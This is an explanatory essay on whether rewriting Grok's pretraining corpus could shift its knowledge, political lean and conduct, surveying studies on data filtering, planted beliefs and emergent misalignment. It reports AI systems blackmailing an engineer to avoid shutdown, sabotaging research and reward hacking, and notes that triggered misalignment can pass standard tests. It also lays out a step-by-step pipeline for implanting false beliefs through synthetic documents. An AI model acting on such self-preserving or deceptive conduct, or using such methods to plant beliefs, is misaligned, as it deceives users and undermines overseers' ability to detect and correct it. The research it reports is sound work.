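Grok can also pass on a political lean without a hidden channel, through the facts it keeps, the sources it relies on and the adjectives it uses. A model with entirely different weights can learn from all of these. Grokipedia suggests this could happen, since its articles are more favourable than Wikipedia's to politicians from economically right-wing parties. Grok wrote that difference into the text, whether it came from Grok's training or from xAI's instructions.

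A rough calculation shows how the lean could build up. Let *x* be the corpus's average lean on some subject, and suppose a model trained on it starts with the same lean. Post-training and the system prompt then push the model a distance *s* to one side. When the model rewrites the corpus, it moves the text a fraction *a* of the way towards its own lean.

If each Grok rewrites the previous version, the lean after the next pass is

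x_new = (1 − a)x + a(x + s) = x + as,

so the corpus moves the same distance every time. If each Grok goes back to the originals, whose lean is x₀, then

x_new = (1 − a)x₀ + a(x + s),

which settles at x₀ + as/(1 − a). With a = 0.2 and s = 1, five passes move the corpus by 1.0 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. In the first case, the text itself ends up leaning as far as xAI had pushed the first Grok, and post-training then pushes the newest Grok further in the same direction.

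Real models won't follow these equations exactly. The push also differs by subject, as it did in xAI's 2025 updates, so a rewritten corpus could drift right on economic questions and left on social ones. xAI could measure the drift by comparing each version with the original documents, but it would train the next Grok only on the rewritten ones.

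## Does the text a model is pretrained on shape its values?

Pretraining text largely determines what a model knows. There is also good evidence that it affects how the finished assistant behaves and what it says about politics, though not always in the way the developer intended. In the main experiment on behavior, adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. In another experiment, including unwanted text in pretraining made a model easier to correct afterwards.

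### What the plan assumes

Musk's plan works only if changing which claims appear in the corpus, or how often they appear, shifts the finished assistant's judgements in the same direction. A different corpus will almost certainly produce a different foundation model, but the difference may not survive post-training.

Suppose a developer pretrains one model on the original corpus and another on an altered one, then gives both the same post-training. Let d₀ be the difference between the two foundation models on some test, and d₁ the difference between the two assistants. The share of the effect that survives is

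d₁ / d₀.

A share of 1 means that post-training left the difference unchanged, and 0 means that post-training eliminated it. The share is negative when the model that starts out worse ends up better, which has happened in at least two experiments.

The answer also depends on what we mean by values. A question about political violence in America could test Grok's knowledge (how many people died in right-wing attacks), its political lean (whether it says the government should do more about them), or its conduct (whether it answers honestly even when that would annoy its owner). A change to the corpus might affect one of these and not the others.

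### Knowledge

The clearest results concern knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted to release models with little knowledge of the biology relevant to weapons, so they removed text on the subject from some of the corpora. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the main corpus. In a gentler version, a small classifier rechecked documents flagged in the last stage of pretraining. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

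When the models had to rate possible answers one at a time, the filtered ones did no better than chance on the removed subject. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the ordinary model. They also resisted relearning the removed subject when trained on about 300 million tokens of text on it, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards added in post-training had withstood.

Deletion therefore works for knowledge that is confined to a small, recognisable set of documents. But the filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Grok can search the web, so a fact that xAI deleted from the corpus could reappear in the search results.

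O'Brien and colleagues also tried something closer to Musk's plan. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite about 24,000 documents on the subject to make them wrong. One version contained errors subtle enough for a non-expert to miss, and the other changed the text radically. The researchers mixed the false documents into the last stage of pretraining, expecting them to suppress the knowledge further. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

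The researchers suspect that the false documents taught the models enough about biology to guess well on the tests, and that Claude's errors, which it made up separately for each document, did not form a coherent false belief. Musk's procedure also goes page by page, but real corrections would be more consistent. If a bridge opened in 1922 and Grok corrects the date on 50 pages, it will write 1922 on all of them, whereas invented dates would differ. This fits Krestnikov's finding that small models discount random errors but can learn a consistent false rule. Rewriting should therefore have the most effect where Grok always gives the same answer, whether or not it is right.

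Models trained only on old text take filtering to an extreme. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a 774-million-parameter model trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914. Given the start of a passage on photography, it continues with advice about collodion and gelatine plates. It is less coherent than a modern model but better at the style of the period. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens from before 1913. In post-training, they limited its answers to words found in the historical sources. Ordinary example answers would presumably have taught it modern language and some modern opinions.

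These projects show that a developer can control what a model knows about the world. They reveal less about its values, since Luo and colleagues' benchmark of 2,344 historical events tests what the model knows and whether it keeps to its cut-off date. A model trained on text up to 1913 would presumably also have the attitudes of that time, for instance about votes for women. The Ranke models, listed in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), would allow a good test because they all have 4 billion parameters but their cut-off dates range from 1913 to 1946. If they gave different answers to the same moral questions, the most likely reason would be the text added between those dates.

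### Political lean

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) measured language models' leanings on social and economic questions and found that the models reinforced the polarisation in their pretraining text. Hate speech and misinformation detectors built on these models inherited the bias, so it can affect people who never ask a model a political question.

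*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) analyzes large samples of the published training data of three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Language models labeled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents were between 1.7 and 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones in the pretraining data, and 4.5 and 6.3 times as common in the two post-training datasets.

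This partly supports Musk's complaint about uncorrected data and Meta's explanation for why leading models lean left. But deleting errors might not change the political balance of the data much, because accurate documents can also lean left. An article arguing for renewable energy, for example, could count as left-leaning even if all its facts were correct.

xAI wouldn't need to rewrite everything just to change the political balance of its training data. In the main corpus behind Olmo 3, one of the three models, 3.84% of the documents leaned left and 2.17% leaned right. Deleting left-leaning documents amounting to 1.67% of the corpus would make the two groups equal. Ceron and colleagues don't recommend this, and equal counts wouldn't necessarily make the corpus neutral.

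The researchers tested whether the models' opinions matched their training data using 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires, such as one proposing free childcare for at least three days a week. They asked each model about each statement 2,160 times, varying the wording. They then scored each model's support for eight broad policies from −1 to 1, and scored its training documents on the same policies. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.88, close to the maximum of 1. For Olmo 3, it was already above 0.9 before post-training.

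Ceron and colleagues warn that a correlation doesn't show that changing the data would change the model. The pretraining corpora also resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model would match a corpus it had never seen almost as well as its own. Correlation ignores strength too, so a model whose opinions were all half as strong would get the same score. The result fits the view that models learn their politics from the web, but it doesn't show how much Grok's politics would change if xAI changed the corpus.

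Better causal evidence comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of six studies published in Nature. In the central experiment, the researchers gave extra pretraining to copies of Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta. One copy learned from news articles that the Chinese government had scripted, another from unscripted articles on similar subjects in the state-controlled press, and a third from ordinary Chinese web pages. All the copies then got the same English post-training.

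The researchers asked 144 questions about Chinese politics, in Chinese. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original in almost 80% of comparisons. The other texts had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on web pages both answered yes. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

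The effect would be harder to produce in a full corpus than it was in this experiment. Llama 2's earlier training data contained very little Chinese text, so the articles had little to compete with. They also came near the end of training, when new text tends to have more influence. But the experiment shows that one-sided political text can change a model's answers, and that the change can survive a simple form of post-training.

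The same kind of text is already in real training data. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open dataset drawn from the web, about 3.1 million documents (1.64% of the total) shared long passages with scripted articles or with a Communist Party study app. The share reached 24% among documents that mentioned certain leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would keep most of the copied text, which is also the problem with Grokipedia.

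Commercial models behave as one would expect if this text had influenced them. Human raters compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time for questions about China, compared with 53% for questions about other subjects. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language where the press was less free. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

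Other factors might lead people writing in Chinese to praise their government more, and Waight and colleagues admit that each study's results, taken alone, could have other explanations. Together, though, the studies are good evidence that whoever controls a large body of text can affect models built by companies they don't control.

*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) compared Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopedia, with the Chinese Wikipedia and found political differences that reflected the censorship. It warned that these differences could spread to programs trained on either encyclopedia, even programs unrelated to politics. Wikipedia and Grokipedia now form a similar pair in English. xAI would have more power over its own corpus than any censor has over the web, because it could promote some text and remove every competing version.

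### Conduct

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether pretraining affects an assistant's conduct. It examines whether a model behaves badly partly because its training text contains so many stories about AI behaving badly. The researchers pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents about AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

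The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can either make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own. The researchers wrote documents about situations like those in 2,671 of the questions and none for the rest, to see whether the effect would spread to situations the added documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each foundation model chose the bad action.

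| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| 1% added on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| 1% added on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than filtering did, and it also helped on questions that none of the documents covered. Many of the added documents describe an AI considering the bad action and explain why the AI rejects it. A model that has read nothing about such situations has no example to follow.

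Much of the improvement survived post-training. After post-training, with a system prompt telling the assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34% of the time, and the model trained on text about well-behaved AI did so 9% of the time. The gap was 36 percentage points before post-training and 25 afterwards, so the surviving share d₁/d₀ is about 0.7. The effect of training on stories about badly behaved AI reversed. After post-training, the model trained on them chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model, so d₁/d₀ is negative.

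These numbers warrant caution. Choosing between two written options is a long way from acting, and a model of this size can't do much as an agent. The researchers had the budget for only one run of each version. The added documents also lowered average scores on standard benchmarks by two to four percentage points. Still, a drop from 40% to 6% on questions the documents hadn't covered is too large to be luck.

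The result confirms the assumption behind Musk's plan but weakens the case for rewriting the corpus. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding 500 million tokens in the last 1% of the foundation model's training. A developer who wanted a better-behaved assistant could do that without rewriting any web pages. The added text was also invented, and some of it took the form of news articles and research papers, which fits poorly with a corpus meant to be free of errors.

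xAI collected web pages for Grok 4.5 until June 2026, so the corpus presumably contains many articles about Grok praising Hitler. Under Musk's plan, Grok would rewrite those articles before xAI trained its successor on them. The experiment suggests that this would help little. Stories about bad conduct did little lasting harm when they appeared throughout pretraining, although they did more when the researchers added them near the end. Adding accurate accounts of Grok refusing to do something harmful would probably help more than rewriting the articles.

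### When unwanted text helps

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) present the main evidence against cleaning a corpus in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on the same clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making each version less toxic and scored the toxicity of its output from 0 to 100. The table gives the results on one of their two tests for the version trained only on clean text and the version with 10% of its text from 4chan.

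| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Without correction, the 4chan version was more toxic than the clean version, but after every kind of correction it was less toxic. With training on pairs of answers, it went from 8.1 points worse than the clean version to 11.4 points better, so the surviving share of the original difference was about −1.4. Toxicity after steering rose again when more than 10% of the pretraining text came from 4chan.

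Li and colleagues' explanation depends on how a model stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers, and there are more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If **v** is the direction for toxicity and **w** is the direction for another concept, both of length 1, their overlap is |**v** · **w**|. Steering pushes the model away from toxicity along **v** while it writes. If the overlap is 0.8, a push of 10 units along **v** also shifts the other concept by 8, and the model gets worse at something unrelated to toxicity.

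In a toy network, the researchers found that a concept overlaps less with others as examples of it become more common. A model trained on plenty of abuse should therefore represent it more distinctly, so a developer can suppress it with less damage. Simple classifiers indeed detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activations of the model trained on 4chan.

Deleting a view from the corpus may leave the model unable to recognise it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that removing the most toxic 9% of a corpus made a model about 1% worse at identifying toxic text and about 18% less likely to produce it. Many developers would accept that result, but the filter left over 90% of the corpus in place, including milder examples of toxic text. Deleting every trace of a view would probably make the model worse at recognising it than this filter did.

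Answering a view is harder than recognising it. Suppose xAI deleted every page claiming that COVID-19 vaccines had killed millions of people. Most rebuttals quote the claim, so a filter would delete many of those as well. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models readily used information in the prompt about a subject that had been removed from their training data. If a user pasted in an article making the vaccine claim, Grok could likewise use its arguments without having been trained on the deleted rebuttals. It might still reason its way to the right answer or find a rebuttal online, but it would be worse prepared than a model trained on both sides. The same applies to views that Musk dislikes. A Grok trained on no articles like those in Rolling Stone would be poor at helping a conservative answer one.

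O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile these findings. Precise knowledge comes from a few documents, so filtering can remove it. A tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge, so a model can acquire it from almost anywhere, and it may need to see bad examples to learn to avoid them. Tice and colleagues' results don't quite fit, since filtering out discussion of AI did improve their model's choices. But they support the idea that bad examples can help, because the best results came from text that showed the bad option and rejected it.

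A developer could also keep the unwanted text and label it. Li and colleagues tested two earlier methods that attach a toxicity rating to each piece of pretraining text and later prompt the model for text with a low rating. Both methods cut toxicity from 41 to about 20 on one test but barely helped on the other. xAI could attach Grok's verdicts of true, partly true or false to the original pages instead of rewriting them. The next model would learn what people claim as well as Grok's verdicts on those claims, and a true statement that Grok wrongly labeled false would stay in the corpus.

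### From small models to Grok

The largest model in any of these training experiments had 13 billion parameters. Musk has talked about an upcoming model with two trillion, roughly 290 times as many as Tice and colleagues' model has. Grok 4.5's corpus is also at least 18 times as large as theirs. The direction of the effects quite likely carries over, since large models also learn by predicting text. The size of the effects is much harder to predict.

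Filtering knowledge out of pretraining data probably gets harder as the corpus and the model grow. A filter that misses one relevant document in a thousand will leave 18 times as many in a corpus that is 18 times as large. A bigger model also needs fewer examples to learn a fact, and can infer some missing facts from the data that remains.

Political influence doesn't seem to fade in larger models. Waight and colleagues found that, on questions about China, the answer in Chinese was the more favourable one in 69% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88% for the larger Claude Opus. The figure also rose from 73% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to 84% for GPT-4o. These models differ in more than size, so the comparison is only suggestive.

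Tice and colleagues say it is unknown how scale changes pretraining's effect on a model's conduct. They cite evidence that habits from pretraining become harder to remove as models and corpora grow. But their post-training was simple, with none of the reinforcement learning that large developers use to teach reasoning and that xAI used for Grok 4. More thorough post-training might erase more of the effect.

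It is also unclear whether the effect depends on the added text's share of the corpus or on its total amount. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens in the version that used them throughout training. In a 10-trillion-token corpus, xAI would need 100 billion tokens to reach 1% if the share matters, but only 5.5 billion, or about 0.06% of the corpus, if the amount matters.

xAI could learn a lot about its own plan from a small experiment. It could pretrain one model on a corpus containing Wikipedia and another on the same corpus with Grokipedia's versions of the same articles, give both the same post-training, and compare their knowledge, politics and conduct. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 chip-hours, so the pair would cost less than 1% of the 8.8 million chip-hours that rewriting 10 trillion tokens would take at REWIRE's speed.

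## Do values taught through documents last, and do they spread as intended?

Documents can teach a trained model new facts and, to some extent, new values, and both can survive later training. It is much harder to control how far they spread. Some alignment training changes a model's behaviour only in situations like those in the training text, while training on 200 answers about economics has shifted a model's views on race and the environment. Most of the experiments below start from an already pretrained model, so they test cheaper alternatives to Musk's plan as well as the assumption behind it.

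### Training on synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning teaches a model a claim by training it on many texts that take the claim for granted. Anthropic researchers described such a pipeline in 2025 and found that it could insert all but the most implausible beliefs. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, adapted it as follows:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences.
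2. Have a language model list kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, then plan, write and revise many examples of each.
3. Put a short tag in front of every document, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
4. Continue training an existing assistant on the mixture, with the same next-token objective as in pretraining.
5. Test whether the model acts on the claim when nobody mentions it.

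The researchers used 40,000 synthetic documents for each claim. Without the tag and the ordinary pages, the model tended to bring up the claim in reply to unrelated questions. Training on many kinds of document worked better than training on paraphrases of the original description.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model merely repeats a planted claim or treats it like something it learned in pretraining. They taught Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, 24 false claims, one at a time. One claim put the usual temperature for baking a cake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

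The researchers tested whether the model used the claim by asking it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They tested whether it would give the claim up by telling it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find mistakes in a text containing the claim, and had a Claude model argue against the claim for four turns.

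The last test looked inside the model. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal numbers, or activations, while it processes a statement. If **h** is the list of activations, the probe calculates

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **h** + b)),

where **w** and b are values fitted on statements known to be true or false. A planted claim passes if the probe classifies it as true and the real fact as false.

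A system prompt asserting the claim did well on the first set of tests, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. Directly editing the weights associated with a fact did poorly throughout. Training on documents worked best, and the model sometimes tried to persuade its opponent with supporting details from the invented world. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to get the same result with fewer resources by training a model to accept whatever facts its prompt contains. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but in long arguments the model still abandoned the claim more readily than one trained on documents.

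Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason at length, to accept false claims. Letting it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering hardly changed its acceptance of them, and it rarely reversed an answer it had settled on early in its reasoning. Musk's procedure relies on Grok catching errors by reasoning at length, so this result supports the circularity objection wherever Grok has no outside evidence to consult.

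### Which claims take hold

The method's success depended mainly on how plausible the claim was. Slocum and colleagues sorted their claims into four groups. They also built a stricter probe, using the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, to look for any consistent difference between planted falsehoods and true statements.

| Kind of false claim | Example | When challenged | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Usually held | Missed all of them |
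| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Usually held | Missed three of five |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually held | Detected |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Detected |

The model trained on the gravity claim used the false law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it, so it is hard to say what the model "believes". *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* considers measurement the core problem in this field, because models have a collection of belief-like tendencies and few clear beliefs that a tester could check. Even the probe's result is ambiguous, because the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than normal web pages do, and the probe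 may have detected that difference.

Musk's complaint about political violence most resembles the claim about the golfer. "The left has been deadlier since 2016" conflicts with published counts but not with basic knowledge of how the world works. There is far more text about political violence than about Dustin Johnson's career, so planting the claim would presumably take more documents. But these results don't suggest that it would be impossible, or that a user could talk Grok out of the claim by quoting the death counts.

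Rewriting the whole corpus would avoid part of this problem. Llama had already learned the correct law of gravity before the researchers tried to replace it, whereas a new foundation model would have no earlier knowledge to overcome. However, Grok would have to change everything in the corpus that implies the old claim. To replace the law of gravity, it would also have to change the orbits of planets and the heights of satellites. To replace a claim about political violence, it would have to change hundreds of local reports about individual attacks, because a capable model could calculate the totals from them.

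True corrections don't have this problem because they already fit the rest of the evidence. If Grok replaced a popular myth with the truth, the remaining documents would tend to support the new version. So the difficulty of overturning a well-supported claim protects somewhat against bad rewriting while hindering good rewriting much less.

Adding documents works well for changing a few claims but poorly for correcting a whole corpus. If each of the 40,000 documents contained 500 tokens, changing one claim would take 20 million tokens. Changing half a million claims would take 10 trillion, which is the low estimate for the size of Grok 4.5's corpus. The English Wikipedia alone may have tens of millions of statements that contradict another. Correcting an obscure date would probably take far fewer documents than correcting a famous one, but the number would have to fall enormously before this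 method was practical for ordinary errors.

### What later training keeps

Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts, not values, which a model may learn differently. A developer who tries to teach values through documents also has to consider how post-training will affect those values.

Two studies show that neither training on documents nor the post-training that follows determines a model's values by itself. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025) tracked the values that models expressed during post-training. When they kept the preference data (examples of better and worse answers) the same but changed the algorithm that learned from it, the models ended up with different values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a written statement of how the model should behave, then gave them identical fine-tuning. The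 models could adopt different values depending on which statement the documents discussed.

The second result is encouraging for Musk's plan because it suggests a corpus can change what a model learns from later training. Two versions of Grok trained on different corpora could see the same examples of honest answers and generalise from them differently. But the first result means xAI could produce the corpus it wants and still change Grok's values by accident when it updates its training software.

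The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), in which Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI about to be shut down finds out about an engineer's affair and can blackmail him. The researchers averaged the misconduct rate over three such tests, covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

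| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that explain the ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of these | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice conversations produced the most surprising result. In them, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only discusses it, yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate, broader audit. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases close to the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

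Much of the effect came from rewriting. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude revised each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped that step, misconduct rose from about 1% to 19%. So using a model to rewrite text to match a written set of values can have a large effect on another model's conduct. But the rewritten text was only 3 million tokens of example conversations, less than a millionth of a corpus like Grok 4.5's.

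Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, along with fictional stories in which AI systems behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. They argue that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on expectations about AI from its pretraining data, which includes a lot of science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if some of its training applied only to a character named Claude.

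The improvement from the documents persisted through reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards good responses. This is better evidence of durability than most experiments provide, because reinforcement learning is a large part of how companies now build assistants. However, the later training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. The experiment didn't test what would happen if the two conflicted, for example if xAI pretrained Grok on one-sided political text and then rewarded it for neutral answers.

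Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was less optimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies the internals of models and has recently spent much of its time investigating incidents in which Claude misbehaved.

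The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Kutasov and colleagues reported the most successful of the many techniques they tried, and they acknowledged that their tests can't rule out misconduct in other situations. They also found that models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think, a gap that remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A first attempt to teach a character will probably fail in part, and the developer will probably need several more. Anthropic could test a new set of example conversations quickly, whereas every new version of a rewritten corpus would require another round of pretraining.

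### When training spreads too far

Training can also change behaviour that the developer did not mean to change. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning models on code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then gave toxic and harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code.

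In the control experiments, secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did insecure code presented as educational material. The educational version still contained the flaws, so the flaws alone can't explain the change. A natural interpretation is that the model learned what sort of assistant would give a user dangerous code without saying so, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

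*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports the effect in four model families, two from OpenAI and two from the open Qwen series. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model may answer one question badly and another well, and that its internal activations before the narrow training partly predict which. A developer might therefore be able to predict some of the bad answers before training.

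Further training can hide the problem without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o that was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model then passed the standard test almost perfectly. But with a system prompt about coding, which resembled the insecure-code training data, it again gave bad answers to two of the eight questions, though rarely.

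If political traits behave the same way, a Grok trained on slanted articles might seem neutral in a survey and show the slant only when someone asks it to write an article. The New York Times' 41 survey questions would not detect that slant.

Text can even affect a model's behaviour by describing it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents discussing Claude's supposed tendency to exploit flaws in how a task is scored. The documents contained no demonstrations of this behaviour, yet they could make it more or less common, depending on what they said. The researchers call the work preliminary. If the result holds up, what newspapers and X users write about Grok will have a small effect on how Grok learns to act.

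What a model learns can spread in unintended ways even when the training examples are harmless. In a follow-up by Betley and colleagues, training on outdated bird taxonomy could change the identity a model seemed to adopt.

The closest evidence to Musk's plan comes from Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They wrote 200 questions about economics and answered them in right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced versions. The prose was dry and academic, the answers were defensible on the facts, and the data passed OpenAI's moderation checks. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each version and measured its lean on subjects the data never mentioned. For each question, the shift was

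Δ = average score after training − average score before training,

where a negative number means a move to the right. Averaged over ten subject areas, right-leaning economics gave −0.19 and left-leaning economics gave +0.17. Mathematics scores stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, so a developer who looked only at ability would have seen nothing wrong. The models trained on right-leaning data even preferred turning right to turning left when asked about physical directions.

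On eight open questions about its view of a particular group of people, the right-leaning economics model produced unsolicited extreme content 28% of the time, versus 0% for the original. But the model may have become less cautious in general as well as more right-leaning, because its answers also became more extreme on prompts designed to elicit hard-left views. Their average extremity rose from 0.11 to 0.31 on a scale of 0 to 1, slightly more than the rise on hard-right prompts.

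Graham and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with putting five of the training examples in the system prompt. On new economics questions, the prompt produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On other subjects, it usually shifted the model's answers in the same direction, but much less. Developers can therefore use a prompt to preview the effects of fine-tuning without training a model, though fine-tuning sometimes changed answers that the prompt did not.

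Other experiments found smaller shifts. Gemma 3, Google's open 12-billion-parameter model, shifted by −0.04 and +0.09. On an established set of opinion questions, GPT-4.1's partisan score moved only from +0.05 to +0.01 after right-leaning training and to +0.07 after left-leaning training. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes similar experiments with liberal and conservative conversations. The shift weakened as the questions got further from the training data, although the training still affected results on a separate test of gender bias.

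### Could "divisive facts" teach a character?

These experiments suggest that the "divisive facts" Musk requested from X users could teach Grok a character as well as the facts. This is an inference, because no published experiment has used a collection like this one, and nobody outside xAI knows whether the company trained on the replies.

A model learns from which statements a document includes. If a document lists 50 true statements that all embarrass the same political side, the easiest way to predict the next statement is to expect another like them. By learning this pattern, the model learns something about the kind of person who writes such lists, and it may apply that when a user asks about vaccines or immigration.

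Two datasets from Graham and colleagues show that true statements can do this. One contained accurate food-safety advice in the voice of a wellness magazine, with talk of pure and contaminated food. The other was marketing copy for dietary supplements, in which research supported every claim but the selection favoured the product. On a test of how firmly a model resists users with dangerous delusions, the original model scored 0.74. It scored 0.58 after fine-tuning on the food-safety advice and 0.59 after fine-tuning on the marketing copy. Accurate food-safety advice in a plain scientific tone had no comparable effect on a separate measure of credulity, and made the model slightly more sceptical. The tone and selection must therefore account for much of the change.

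A good objection to this argument is that a corpus contains a great deal of other text. Graham and colleagues trained only on their 200 answers, going through them four times. When they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-leaning model kept about half its shift, while the right-leaning one still differed significantly from the original on only two of ten subjects. If xAI kept 100,000 replies of 50 tokens each, they would make up 0.00005% of a 10-trillion-token corpus. Spread evenly through pretraining, they would probably change Grok's character very little.

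That argument holds only if the facts stay a small and separate part of the corpus. Musk proposed adding missing information to every document, and if Grok used the replies as a guide to what was missing, the same selection of facts would appear on millions of pages. Writing them in an encyclopedic style wouldn't neutralise their effect either, since dry academic answers in the economics experiment shifted GPT-4.1 more than the same content in a chatty tone. The risk is also greater if xAI uses the replies in post-training, where a few hundred examples can matter.

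The inference applies equally to a list of facts chosen to embarrass conservatives, and human-written text already contains many one-sided selections. Musk could argue that Grok learned its present character from such a corpus. He may be partly right, but the remedy would then be a selection that embarrasses both sides about equally, which he didn't request. Balance is also hard to define. Training on the balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 somewhat to the right, perhaps because it started on the left.

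xAI could test the inference in an afternoon. It could put five of the divisive facts into a system prompt, ask Grok about unrelated subjects, and see which way the answers move. A shift would be a warning, though the lack of one wouldn't prove that training on the facts was safe.

### Four ways to change a model

The table compares Musk's plan with three alternative ways of changing Grok, which differ in price and in other ways. It estimates the cost of writing the text from REWIRE's speed of about 0.9 chip-hours per million tokens.

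| Method | Cost | Reach | Durability | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the corpus | About 8.8 million chip-hours for 10 trillion tokens, plus a new pretraining run | Any subject, including millions of minor facts | Probably high for facts; uncertain for values | Very hard without access to the corpus |
| Adding documents | About 440 chip-hours for 500 million tokens, plus a little training | Chosen claims and traits, with some spread | Good in the few tests so far | Hard; probes catch less plausible falsehoods |
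| Post-training | A few million tokens can be enough | Mainly conduct and tone; may stay narrow or spread too far | Lasts until further training, and may survive it in some contexts | Moderate; testers can compare versions, but triggers may hide a trait |
| System prompt | A few lines of text | Every conversation, often including irrelevant ones | Ends when the operator deletes it; weak under challenge | Easy if the prompt leaks or the company publishes it |

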